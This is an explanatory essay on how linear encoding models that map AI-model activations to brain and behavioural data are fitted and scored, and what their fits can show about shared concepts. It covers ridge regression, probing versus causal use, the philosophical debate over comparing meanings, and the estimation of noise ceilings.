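# What linear encoding-model fits can and cannot show about shared concepts

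## How a linear encoding model is fitted and scored

A linear encoding model is a statistical model that predicts how a brain, or a person's behaviour, responds to a stimulus. Its prediction is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the stimulus. An experimenter can write the features by hand, for instance by noting whether a film clip shows an animal. In much recent work, researchers instead give an artificial neural network the same pictures or sentences that volunteers receive in a brain scanner, and use the network's internal activity as the features. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies of language models from 2023 to 2025 and found that 22 used this method.

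When the weighted sum predicts brain activity well, researchers often call the AI model brain-like, and some conclude that it represents the world much as people do. The evidence for that conclusion is a score whose meaning depends on how researchers obtain it.

### Fitting the weights

Suppose volunteers look at 1,000 photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue, and after some processing each voxel has one response per photograph. The researchers then run the same photographs through an AI model, which processes each image in a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers pick one layer and store its activations for every photograph.

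The researchers now have two tables with a row for each photograph. X holds the activations, with a column per feature, and Y holds the brain responses, with a column per voxel. If the layer has 768 units and the study covers 5,000 voxels, X is 1,000 by 768 and Y is 1,000 by 5,000. The researchers then look for a 768 by 5,000 table of weights, W, that makes the product XW close to Y. These 3.84 million weights form the mapping from model to brain. Nothing in the AI model fixes them in advance, so the researchers estimate them all from the brain data.

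In practice, researchers fit 5,000 separate regressions with 768 weights each. In their tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) say a typical fMRI dataset has about 100,000 voxels, which would mean about 77 million weights for the same layer. Films and speech require more weights because the blood response trails the stimulus by several seconds, so researchers enter each feature at several delays and fit a weight for each. Five delays would take the smaller example from 3.84 million weights to 19.2 million.

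Ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a regression, picks the weights that minimise the squared error. With 768 weights and at most 1,000 data points per voxel, it will fit noise along with signal. If the features outnumber the photographs, it can usually reproduce the responses exactly, even when those responses are pure noise. The standard remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, used it to compare the image model DINOv3 with human brains:

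$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - XW\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|W\|_2^2$$

The first term is the total squared gap between measured and predicted responses. The second is the sum of all squared weights, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. At λ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary least squares, and as λ grows the weights shrink towards zero. The minimum has an exact solution, $\hat{W} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$, where I is the identity matrix.

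Ridge regression shrinks the weights unevenly. It multiplies the least-squares weight along each direction by s²/(s² + λ), where s is the singular value of X that measures how much the activations vary along that direction across the photographs. With λ = 100, a direction with s = 100 keeps 99 percent of its weight and one with s = 5 keeps 20 percent. A layer therefore has a scoring advantage if its largest directions of variation line up with the brain's responses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe the penalty as a prior, an assumption made before looking at the data that the weights follow a bell curve centered on zero.

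### Predicting stimuli left out of the fit

A good fit to the photographs used to set the weights proves little, because a flexible enough regression will fit any data. Researchers therefore test the weights on stimuli they left out of the fitting. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) fitted their weights on 80 percent of the stimuli and predicted the responses to the other 20 percent, repeating this five times with a different fifth left out. In the example above, each round would use 800 photographs for fitting and 200 for testing.

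Trying many values of λ on the test stimuli and keeping the best one would let the test data leak into the fit. Researchers usually avoid this with nested cross-validation, in which they split the training stimuli again and choose λ on the inner split. They use the test stimuli only after choosing λ.

How far a result generalizes depends on which data the researchers held out for testing. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish predicting new measurements of responses to the same stimuli from predicting responses to new stimuli of the same kind, and rank both below predicting responses to stimuli from a different population. Most encoding studies use new stimuli of the same kind. Weights fitted on one set of natural photographs that also predict responses to another set support a claim about natural photographs, but a claim about line drawings would need a separate test.

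In language data, sentences come in passages, and brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other for reasons partly unrelated to the sentences. This complicates held-out testing. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) contrast two ways to hold out test data. A contiguous split holds out whole passages, while a shuffled split assigns sentences individually, so a test sentence may have neighbours from its own passage in the training set.

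### Correlation, R squared and the choice of layer

Researchers usually compute a score for each voxel and then average, and they have two common ways of computing it. Pearson's correlation r measures whether predicted and measured responses rise and fall together. Out-of-sample R squared measures how much closer the predictions come than a constant guess at the mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the model's predictions}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

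Each squared error is a total over all the test stimuli, and the mean is that of the measured responses to them. Unlike correlation, R squared penalizes errors of scale and offset. If a voxel responds to three test images with 1, 2 and 3 and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 but R squared is −6, far worse than the 0 the model would get by predicting the mean every time.

When predictions correlate positively with the data, R squared is at most r squared, and equals it only if the predictions have the right mean and spread. Correlations therefore look larger than the share of variance explained. Raugel and colleagues report an r of 0.45 in the best voxel and an average of 0.09 across voxels, which correspond to at most 20 percent and less than 1 percent of the variance. Raw scores like these are low partly because brain recordings are noisy, so many studies divide them by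 a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach.

The procedure so far uses one layer, but a large model has dozens, and researchers commonly repeat the procedure for each layer and report the best score. GPT2-xl, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers. The highest of 48 noisy scores will tend to overstate the model's performance slightly if researchers use the same test data to pick the layer and to report its score. For this reason, Schrimpf and colleagues also checked their choice of layer on separate data.

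Some studies treat the best layer as a finding. Raugel and colleagues found that early layers of DINOv3 best predict early visual cortex and that late layers best predict later regions, including prefrontal cortex. The correlation between a region's distance from the first visual area, V1, and the depth of its best layer was 0.38. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports a similar ordering in monkeys, where the best layer for the mid-level visual area V4 was higher than the best layer for V1. That ordering disappeared in a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights, so the layered architecture alone cannot explain it.

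### Neurons, electrodes and human judgments

The same method works for measurements other than voxels. In monkeys, a column of Y can hold the firing rate at one recording site during a fraction of a second after each image appears. In patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG), it can hold the signal at one electrode. Magnetoencephalography measures magnetic fields outside the head many times a second, so researchers can fit separate weights for each time point. The method also works for behaviour, and Schrimpf and colleagues used it to predict how long people took to read each word of a story.

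Judgments of similarity call for a different use of the weights. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, worked with 1.46 million responses to an odd-one-out task, in which people see pictures of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. There is no response to a single picture here, only a choice among three. So the researchers fitted a square matrix W that transforms the model's own feature space, and defined the similarity of images i and j after the transformation as

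$$S_{ij} = (W x_i)^\top (W x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the list of activations for image i. The probability that people see images a and b as the closest pair, and so reject the third, is $\exp(S_{ab})$ divided by the sum of the same expression over all three pairs. The researchers chose the W that made the observed choices most probable, again with a ridge penalty. For a layer of 768 units W has about 590,000 entries. It stretches some directions of the space and squeezes others, and two objects that were far apart in the original model can end up as neighbours.

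The best models matched people's choices on 60 to 61.5 percent of triplets of objects not used in the fitting. Chance is 33 percent, and no model could exceed about 67 percent because people often disagree with each other. The same W also improved the match to two other datasets, in which volunteers had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, so it evidently captured something more general than how people respond in one task. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) later extended the approach by also fitting how uncertain people are about each choice.

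### Decoding, RSA and CKA

A decoder runs the regression in the opposite direction, using brain activity to predict a property of the stimulus, such as whether the picture showed a cat or a dog. If it succeeds, this shows that the brain region carries information about the property in a form that a simple readout can use. This can be a weak result because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out, a decoder could use activity in the retina to distinguish two particular photographs, even though the retina does not group pictures of cats together.

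Representational similarity analysis (RSA) usually doesn't use fitted weights. The researcher computes how dissimilar the brain's responses are for every pair of stimuli (499,500 pairs for 1,000 photographs), does the same for the model's activations, and correlates the two lists. Kriegeskorte and Douglas place RSA and linear encoding at opposite ends of a scale of flexibility. Standard RSA uses the model's distances unchanged, while an encoding model can combine the features in any linear way that improves the prediction.

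Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is similar to RSA. Its value stays the same when a system's feature space is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but changes when a single direction is stretched. An unpenalised regression would compensate for that stretch by adjusting its weights and make the same predictions. Two systems can therefore have high linear predictivity and a low CKA.

### How a good fit came to stand for brain-likeness

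The modern practice of inferring similarity from fit took shape in vision research. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images of objects on cluttered backgrounds. IT is the last stage of the pathway that supports object recognition. The researchers ran the same images through nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, and fitted a weighted sum of each network's outputs to the responses at each site. Networks that categorised the objects better also predicted IT responses better. The correlation between categorisation performance and IT prediction was 0.55 among networks with randomly drawn settings and 0.78 among those the team had tuned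 for categorisation.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network and optimised it only for recognition, on a different set of objects. Its top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, about twice as much as the best earlier models, and its next-to-last layer predicted V4 best. As a control, they tested an imaginary observer that knew every object's category. It predicted IT significantly less well than the network did, so the network's fit reflected more than category labels. They concluded that pressure to recognise objects had directly shaped the neural mechanisms, and that a network under similar pressure develops similar responses. They had tuned only the model's linear weights to neural data.

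Schrimpf and colleagues extended this approach to language. They compared 43 models, ranging from simple tables that assign each word a fixed list of numbers to transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. The brain data came from people reading passages or listening to stories in a scanner, and from people reading sentences while ECoG electrodes recorded their brain activity. GPT2-xl performed best overall, reaching close to 100 percent of the noise ceiling for the passages and the sentences, and 32 percent for the stories. These percentages are ratios of correlations, whereas Yamins and colleagues reported shares of variance. On a variance scale, the 32 percent would be about 10 percent.

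Across the 43 models, brain score correlated with skill at predicting the next word (r = 0.44) but not with performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammaticality. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. They also scored untrained models, whose internal weights were random, by fitting only the mapping to the brain. Untrained GPT2-xl averaged about 51 percent of the ceiling, while a random embedding with as many dimensions but no transformer structure stayed below 15 percent. They inferred that the architecture contributes to the match, but Hadidi and colleagues dispute this in their re-analysis.

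Both papers drew conclusions about what brains are optimised for and which architectures resemble them. Neither concluded that a network has human concepts, and Schrimpf and colleagues wrote that language models remained far from human-level understanding. Later papers make stronger claims. López-Cardona and colleagues read their 25 studies as converging evidence that models and brains may share abstract representational structures. Raugel and colleagues present their results as an account of how networks "come to see the world as humans do", after defining a representation as "linearly readable information".

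## What "the same concepts" could mean, and the argument from a good fit

Linearly readable information is weak evidence that a model sees the world as people do. A model can have such information and still group objects in ways no person would, or not use the information at all. Researchers nonetheless often infer shared concepts directly from encoding scores. For example, *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) fitted voxelwise encoding models that predict the brain activity of native speakers of three languages from language-model features. It concluded that brains and models both encode conceptual meaning in a way partly independent of the language that conveys it.

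It isn't settled what it means for a model and a brain to share "the same concepts." The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, an essay on comparing brains and AI models, lists what it means for two neural systems to be alike as an open question. Researchers also disagree about what good fits show, most recently in a 2026 dispute between Nastase and colleagues and Murphy. The phrase "the same concepts" can stand for at least six claims, and evidence for one may not be much evidence for another.

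### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

In the weakest sense, two systems share concepts if the same information can be read out of both with weighted sums of their units. Suppose one system has ten units, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and another has four units that hold the digit in binary, so that 7 is 0111. You can distinguish odd digits from even ones in the first system by adding the units for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and in the second by reading the last unit. Similar sums over the ten units recover the whole binary code. But no weighted sum of the four binary units equals 1 for 7 and 0 for every other digit, and the best weighted sums capture only 44 percent of the variance in the ten units. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation of this kind, which decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features even though the two representational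 schemes differ.

A stronger claim is that the two systems span the same subspace, so that every feature of each is a weighted sum of the other's features. If the systems have equal numbers of features and X and Y are their activation tables, this means that Y = XA for some invertible matrix A. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists this among six kinds of transformation under which researchers treat representations as equivalent. Predicting the brain from a model tests only half of the claim, because it can show that the brain's responses lie within the span of the model's features, but the model may still have many features that the brain lacks. The claim also becomes empty when a layer has more units than there are stimuli, because all activation tables of full rank (roughly, those with no redundant rows) then count as equivalent, as Klabunde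 and colleagues note.

Two systems can span the same subspace and still differ in which things they represent as similar. Suppose each has one unit for whether an object is alive and one for its size. The first system assigns a mouse (1, 0), an elephant (1, 1) and a truck (0, 1), which puts the elephant as far from the truck as from the mouse. The second system multiplies the first number by ten, so the elephant is ten times as far from the truck as from the mouse, even though a regression can undo the scaling exactly.

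The claim that two systems have the same representational geometry rules this out, because the distances between stimuli must then be the same in both, up to an overall scale. Formally, Y = aXQ, where a is a positive number and Q is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that orthogonal transformations preserve the distances between examples, while invertible transformations do not always do so.

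Two systems can have the same geometry but very different units. If we rotate the first system above by 45 degrees, all the distances stay the same, but each unit now mixes life with size, and one of them gives the mouse and the truck the same value. Two systems have the same individual units only if Y = XP, where P only reorders the columns, so that each unit has a counterpart with the same responses. This matters when an axis has a meaning of its own, as in word representations whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". A good linear fit is poor evidence that two systems share individual units. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the "feature fallacy" of taking a model's success as support for its particular features when many other feature sets span the same space. A ridge penalty reduces the ambiguity, but infinitely many feature sets would still make identical predictions.

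Two networks can have identical hidden units but use them differently. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the second one. We can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, yet that unit has no effect on the output. Suppose we disconnect the second unit and make the output the sum of the first and third. The hidden layer and the answer stay the same, but the output now depends on two units that had no effect on it before. Two systems make the same causal use of some information only if changing the signal that carries it in each system changes their behaviour in the same way.

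The strongest claim is that two systems have the same concept, meaning that they classify new cases the same way and that the concept plays a similar role in their inferences. Suppose two systems reject every poisonous mushroom in a set of photographs, and both start accepting them when researchers erase the signal behind the rejections. If all the poisonous mushrooms in the set are red with white spots, one system may be detecting poison and the other red caps. A photograph of a death cap, which is deadly but greenish, could reveal the difference. Even if both systems rejected the death cap, one system might infer that soup made from it is dangerous while the other did not.

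Philosophers dispute the part about inference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor argued against every theory in which a concept's role in thought determines its content. He held that concepts are unstructured atoms that get their content from informational relations to things in the world.

Among the first four claims, each implies the next. Systems with the same units have the same geometry, and systems with the same geometry span the same subspace. The claims about causal use and concepts don't continue this order neatly. Two people can presumably share the concept of poison without matching neuron for neuron, and Klabunde and colleagues note that similar outputs can come from different representations.

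### A signal for "poisonous" that only one system uses

Suppose two neural networks decide from photographs which mushrooms a robot should pick for the kitchen. In both, a weighted sum of one layer's activations separates poisonous mushrooms from edible ones with 95 percent accuracy. The first network's decision depends on this signal. The second network has the signal because it learned to tell species apart in earlier training, but it now picks the largest mushrooms.

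If a region of the human brain tracks whether a mushroom is poisonous, an encoding model could predict that region equally well from either network, because the regression uses only the layer's activations, not any later processing. The two layers could even be identical unit for unit. The networks would then satisfy each of the first four claims and get the same encoding scores.

The second network may have the concept even though it picks poisonous mushrooms, since a person who knows that a mushroom is poisonous may serve it anyway. Whether the network has the concept depends on whether the signal affects anything it does, such as how it answers a question about safety. If researchers could change the signal at will without altering any output on any task, the researcher with the regression could detect poison, but it is hard to see in what sense the network could.

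Real models contain such unused signals. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in an image. This kind of model divides the image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch, plus a summary token for the whole image. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from a single token. They also copied a token's activations from the model's run on one image into its run on another (activation patching) and checked whether the model's answer changed.

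In the final layers, the probes predicted the count from object tokens with over 90 percent accuracy, but patching those tokens didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate on object tokens, yet patching one could change the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang confirmed the pattern on 20 pairs of images. Some of it follows from the model's design, since the model takes its answer from the summary token, which object tokens at the last layer can't affect. This is a problem for encoding studies because a researcher who tries every layer and keeps the best-scoring one could select activations that the model never uses.

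Another way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see whether performance drops. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) divides it into four checks: the model contains the information, removing it hurts performance, removing the same amount of random information hurts less, and adding the information back restores performance. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about fine-grained parts of speech, accuracy at predicting words fell by 81.8 percentage points. Removing information about named entities lowered it by 10.8 points. Other properties, such as markers of phrases, could also be read from the model, but it did not use them to predict words. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that some highly accurate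 probes exploit the format of the task.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that imperfect erasure makes any causal conclusion from the test less clear. It also distinguishes the test from patching, which examines whether a signal is enough to produce a behaviour.

### Information in the brain that the brain may not use

Neuroscientists have the same problem, and they can rarely settle it by erasing a signal from a human brain. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. The dictum's defenders point out that a linear decoder computes roughly what a single downstream neuron could compute, so the brain could read whatever the decoder can.

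Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between conditions, including differences that arise from how a scanner samples the tissue. In one fMRI experiment, decoders identified the direction of motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 but only 65 percent from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ encode direction, while fewer than half of V1 cells are sensitive to it. Decoders can also miss information that is present. Researchers could not decode face identity from fMRI of certain face-selective areas in macaques, although single-neuron recordings showed that cells there represent it strongly.

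Behaviour gives some evidence of which information the brain uses. In another experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people judged the category of shapes, and researchers could decode the category both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, a later region involved in object recognition. The information was stronger when people answered correctly, but only in the later region. This suggests that the brain relied on the later region but does not prove it, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without being the source.

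The criticism concerns decoding, but it applies to encoding models too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas hold that a pattern of activity represents something only if it serves to convey the information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A significant result from either kind of model shows that information is present, but a claim about its function needs separate support. A high encoding score could therefore come from matching a signal that the model doesn't use with one that the brain doesn't use.

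Ritchie and colleagues still see value in decoding. They recommend using the structure of neural activity to predict behaviour through a psychological model. For example, if a boundary in activity space separates two categories, stimuli far from the boundary should be easier to categorise. In fMRI and MEG experiments, people did respond faster to them. Ritchie and colleagues regard such results as promising, but not yet enough to establish what the brain represents.

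### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore on comparing meanings

The idea that distances between patterns of activity capture meaning has a longer history in philosophy. Laakso and Cottrell (2006) recount in *Churchland on Connectionism* that Paul Churchland became the leading advocate of neural networks among philosophers with a 1986 paper. On his view, which critics called state-space semantics, a concept is a location in a space of possible activation patterns, and concepts are similar when they lie close together. His illustration for faces had three dimensions, though he thought the real space probably had at least twenty.

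Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness makes sense only within a single space. To compare one person's concept with another's, we would first have to establish that both spaces have the same dimensions. But to do that, we would have to decide whether two dimensions mean the same thing, which raises the original problem of sameness of meaning again.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions need not match as long as the distances do. They proposed a form of what neuroscientists now call representational similarity analysis, correlating the distances between stimuli in one network with those in the other:

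$$\text{similarity}(X, Y) = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(\|x_i - x_j\|,\; \|y_i - y_j\|\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two networks' activations for stimulus i. The measure works for networks of different sizes.

Laakso and Cottrell tested their measure on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five categories. They encoded the samples in four ways to imitate species with different senses. Three encodings used measurements of reflected light, and networks trained on different ones correlated above 0.8. The fourth used only each sample's serial number in a list ordered by colour, and produced somewhat lower correlations. In a second experiment, networks with between 3 and 10 hidden units correlated at 0.93 on average when they shared an encoding. The correlation was only about 0.3 between networks trained on light measurements and those trained on serial numbers, which Laakso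 and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. They called their measure a robust criterion of content similarity. But all the networks learned the same five labels, so the shared task may explain much of the agreement.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that this answers the wrong question. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while the dimensions of a semantic space are properties such as hardness. They thought the method might show how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but not how minds with different beliefs can share a concept. Suppose you and I place rocks at the same point on scales of hardness, colour and weight, but you also have a scale of animacy and believe rocks are more animate than turtles. Our concepts of a rock agree on every dimension we share, but they still seem very different.

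This example is a stronger objection to Churchland's proposal to find the smaller space inside the larger one than to the distance measure. Laakso and Cottrell compute distances in the whole space, so a system that represented rocks as animate would place them nearer to animals, and the distances would change. But the score might barely change, because moving one of 627 stimuli affects at most 626 of the 196,251 distances, or 0.3 percent. Fodor and Lepore make a related point about similarity in general, which is always similarity in some respect. A landscape with a hungry tiger closely resembles the same landscape without one, but an animal needs to represent the difference to survive there.

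They also anticipate the problem of causal use. A pattern of activity that triggers flight in a small brain may have no such function when the same neurons, with the same connections to each other, are part of a larger brain, because the pattern's effect depends on what else those neurons connect to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the distance measure answers the objection about different architectures, but that a traditional theory of meaning based on similarity alone faces severe obstacles. Most defenders of similarity-based accounts reject the demands of such a theory. The encyclopedia also describes a problem Calvo Garzón raised in 2003. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so if everything they know shapes the concept, their patterns for "grandmother" will be far apart even though both plainly have the concept. A similarity measure can therefore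 miss shared concepts as well as falsely indicate them.

### The argument in five premises

An encoding score can still form part of a case for shared concepts. Spelled out, the inference runs as follows:

1. The model's score is near the noise ceiling.
2. The predicted brain signal concerns concepts.
3. A model without those concepts would have scored lower.
4. The match lies in the model's features, and the fitted mapping does not supply it.
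5. The match holds in both directions, from model to brain and from brain to model, and for new kinds of stimuli.

Therefore, the model and the brain share the concepts.

The first premise gives little support without the second. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) found that models predicted a brain region better when it responded more consistently to the same concept. This relationship was weak when people looked at pictures (r = 0.17), because models that process both images and text also predicted visual areas well, and those areas encode images but not necessarily concepts.

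The third premise determines how much a score should change anyone's mind. Suppose that a model with human concepts has a 90 percent chance of scoring near the ceiling, and a model without them has an 80 percent chance. A score near the ceiling should then raise someone's confidence that the model has human concepts from 50 percent to about 53 percent. If a model without human concepts had only a 10 percent chance, the same score should raise that confidence from 50 percent to 90 percent.

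Kriegeskorte and Douglas make a similar point about the "single-model-significance fallacy", which is treating a model's ability to explain significant variance as evidence for that model. They compare it to a significant linear correlation, which shows that two variables are related but not that the relationship is linear. Even a bad model can explain significant variance, especially if it has many fitted parameters. They recommend testing several models, measuring how much of the explainable variance each accounts for, and comparing them statistically.

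How many of the premises a researcher has to defend depends on which of the six claims is at stake:

| Claim | Premises needed | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Same readable information | 2 and 3 | A reliable score on new stimuli, which can be well below the ceiling |
| Same subspace | 1, 2, 3 and the two-way part of 5 | Enough stimuli that the features cannot fit them all automatically |
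| Same geometry | 1 to 4 | A mapping limited to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling |
| Same units | 1 to 4 | A mapping limited to pairing units one to one |
| Same causal use | 2, 3 and 4 | Interventions on the signal in both systems |
| Same concept | 2, 3, 4 and the new-stimuli part of 5 | Evidence of causal use, and tests of inference |

The fourth premise means different things for different claims in the table. The mapping may stretch and recombine features freely if the claim is about a subspace, but not if it is about geometry, because stretching could create the distances that the claim is about. For a claim about causal use, the model's later layers must use the combination of features that predicts brain activity.

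Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because none of them concerns what either system does with the signal. The second mushroom-picking network could satisfy all five. A defender might answer that training tends to preserve information a model needs, so the model probably uses a strong signal. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but the idle tokens in Huang and Chang's counting model are an exception, and researchers can test the assumption directly in an AI model by intervening on the features that produced the score.

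## Noise ceilings and what a full score means

The first premise of the argument is that the model's score is near the noise ceiling. Brain responses vary even when the stimulus stays the same. A voxel might respond to a photograph of a dog with 1.2 and, ten minutes later, to the same photograph with 0.7. A model whose only input is the photograph will predict the same value both times, so it will be wrong at least once. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could get despite this variation, and researchers have to estimate it.

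### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose each response is the sum of a signal, which is the same every time the stimulus appears, and noise, which differs every time and is unrelated to the signal. Averaging the responses from n presentations, or trials, leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by n. The reliability of the average is the signal's share of the variance:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}$$

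Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the signal across stimuli and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance of a single trial.

The best prediction anyone could make is the signal itself. Its covariance with the averaged response is $\sigma_s^2$, because the noise is unrelated to it. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

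The highest possible correlation is therefore the square root of the reliability. The tutorial *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that no function of the stimulus can exceed this value.

For example, if the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 1.5 per trial, averaging three trials cuts the noise variance to 0.5. The reliability is then 1/1.5 = 0.667, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.816. A model with a raw correlation of 0.60 has a corrected score of 0.60/0.816 = 0.735. The square of that score is 0.54, so the model explains 54 percent of the explainable variance.

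The corrected score estimates how well the predictions would correlate with the noise-free signal, so it shouldn't depend on the number of trials. With ten trials, the ceiling in this example would be 0.933 and the model's raw correlation would rise to about 0.69, but its corrected score would still be 0.735. This lets researchers compare scores from datasets of different quality.

The correction covers only noise in the test data. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues point out in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (2019) that the usual definition of the noise ceiling assumes unlimited training data. Their simulations had 126 training stimuli and 128 features. A regression can't estimate the weights precisely from so few stimuli, so even a model with exactly the right features will usually score below the ceiling. A score below the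 ceiling is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks something.

### Confusing correlation with variance

The square root in the formula is easy to forget. Researchers often measure reliability by correlating two halves of the data. The result is the highest share of variance a model could explain, but because it is itself a correlation, it is easily mistaken for the highest correlation a model could reach. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* reviews the literature and concludes that this mistaken reading is the most common one. In the example above, the mistake would put the ceiling at 0.667 instead of 0.816, and the model would seem to have reached 90 percent of it.

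Reporting a ratio of correlations as a share of variance is a mistake. *TRIBE* (2025) presents a model that predicts fMRI responses to films across the whole brain. It reports an average corrected correlation of 0.54 and describes this as 54 percent of the explainable variance. The share of variance is the square of that ratio, so the model explains closer to 29 percent.

### Estimating the ceiling from repeats and from other people

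Researchers can't observe the signal without noise, so they infer its variance from how consistent the responses are. In the split-half method, they divide the trials for each stimulus into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages across stimuli. Each half has only half the trials, so they correct the correlation r upwards to 2r/(1 + r), then take the square root to get the ceiling. With four trials and the variances above, the two halves would correlate at 0.571. The correction gives 0.727, the same reliability as the first formula gives for four trials, and the ceiling is 0.853. Charles Spearman and William Brown published this correction in 1910 for mental tests, where the halves were sets of questions.

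Another method measures the noise variance directly from the spread of responses to the same stimulus. The signal variance is then the total variance minus the noise variance that remains after averaging.

Both methods need many repeats to be accurate. The tutorial's author worked in a laboratory that typically recorded monkey neurons' responses to hundreds of images, with about 50 repeats of each. Brain-imaging studies often have far fewer repeats. *TRIBE* used two viewings of each film, and *AVID* (2026), an fMRI dataset on mental imagery, has two responses to each stimulus.

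Some studies report a lower and an upper bound on the noise ceiling. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, and had 80 responses to each test image. The researchers compared their model's predictions with the average of 40 responses. The lower bound was the correlation between that average and the average of the other 40. The upper bound was its correlation with the average of all 80, which includes the same 40 responses and therefore some of the same noise. If the noise in an average of 40 had half the variance of the signal, the bounds would be 0.667 and 0.913, and the true ceiling would be 0.816.

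When each person hears a story or watches a film only once, researchers can't compare repeats, so they estimate the noise ceiling from other people's responses. They can correlate one person's responses with the average of everyone else's, or fit a regression that predicts one person's responses from the others'.

Human judgments need a noise ceiling too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimated one for ratings of how authentic images look by repeatedly splitting 25 raters into groups of 12 and 13. It also accounted for noise in the models, since two networks with the same architecture make somewhat different predictions after separate training runs. If human reliability were 0.667 and model reliability were 0.9, the highest observable correlation would be about √(0.667 × 0.9) = 0.775.

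### How a score can pass 100 percent

No model can exceed the true noise ceiling except by chance, but many models exceed the estimated one. One reason is that random noise can push a voxel's raw correlation above its estimated ceiling, as *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) notes.

Bias in the estimates is a more serious problem. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for the common estimators and tested them on simulated data with a known ceiling. When every trial contained the same signal, the repeated-trial methods recovered the ceiling, apart from errors that shrink with more stimuli. When the signal differed between trials, the methods counted part of the difference as noise and underestimated the ceiling. Signals differ most between people, but one person's response can also change as a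 picture becomes familiar. For recordings of 16 people watching an episode of the TV series *Sherlock*, Maier and colleagues concluded that the true ceiling for the averaged response could lie anywhere between the estimate and 1.

They found a similar bias in the method that Schrimpf and colleagues introduced for language data, which produced the ceiling that GPT2-xl nearly reached. The method predicts one person's responses from those of a growing pool of other people and extrapolates to an infinite pool. The extrapolation assumes that the predictions stop improving quickly and ignores the extra error from fitting more predictors. Both flaws lower the estimated ceiling, which may explain why studies using this method often report scores above it. GPT2-xl's near-perfect score may therefore reflect a low ceiling as well as a good model.

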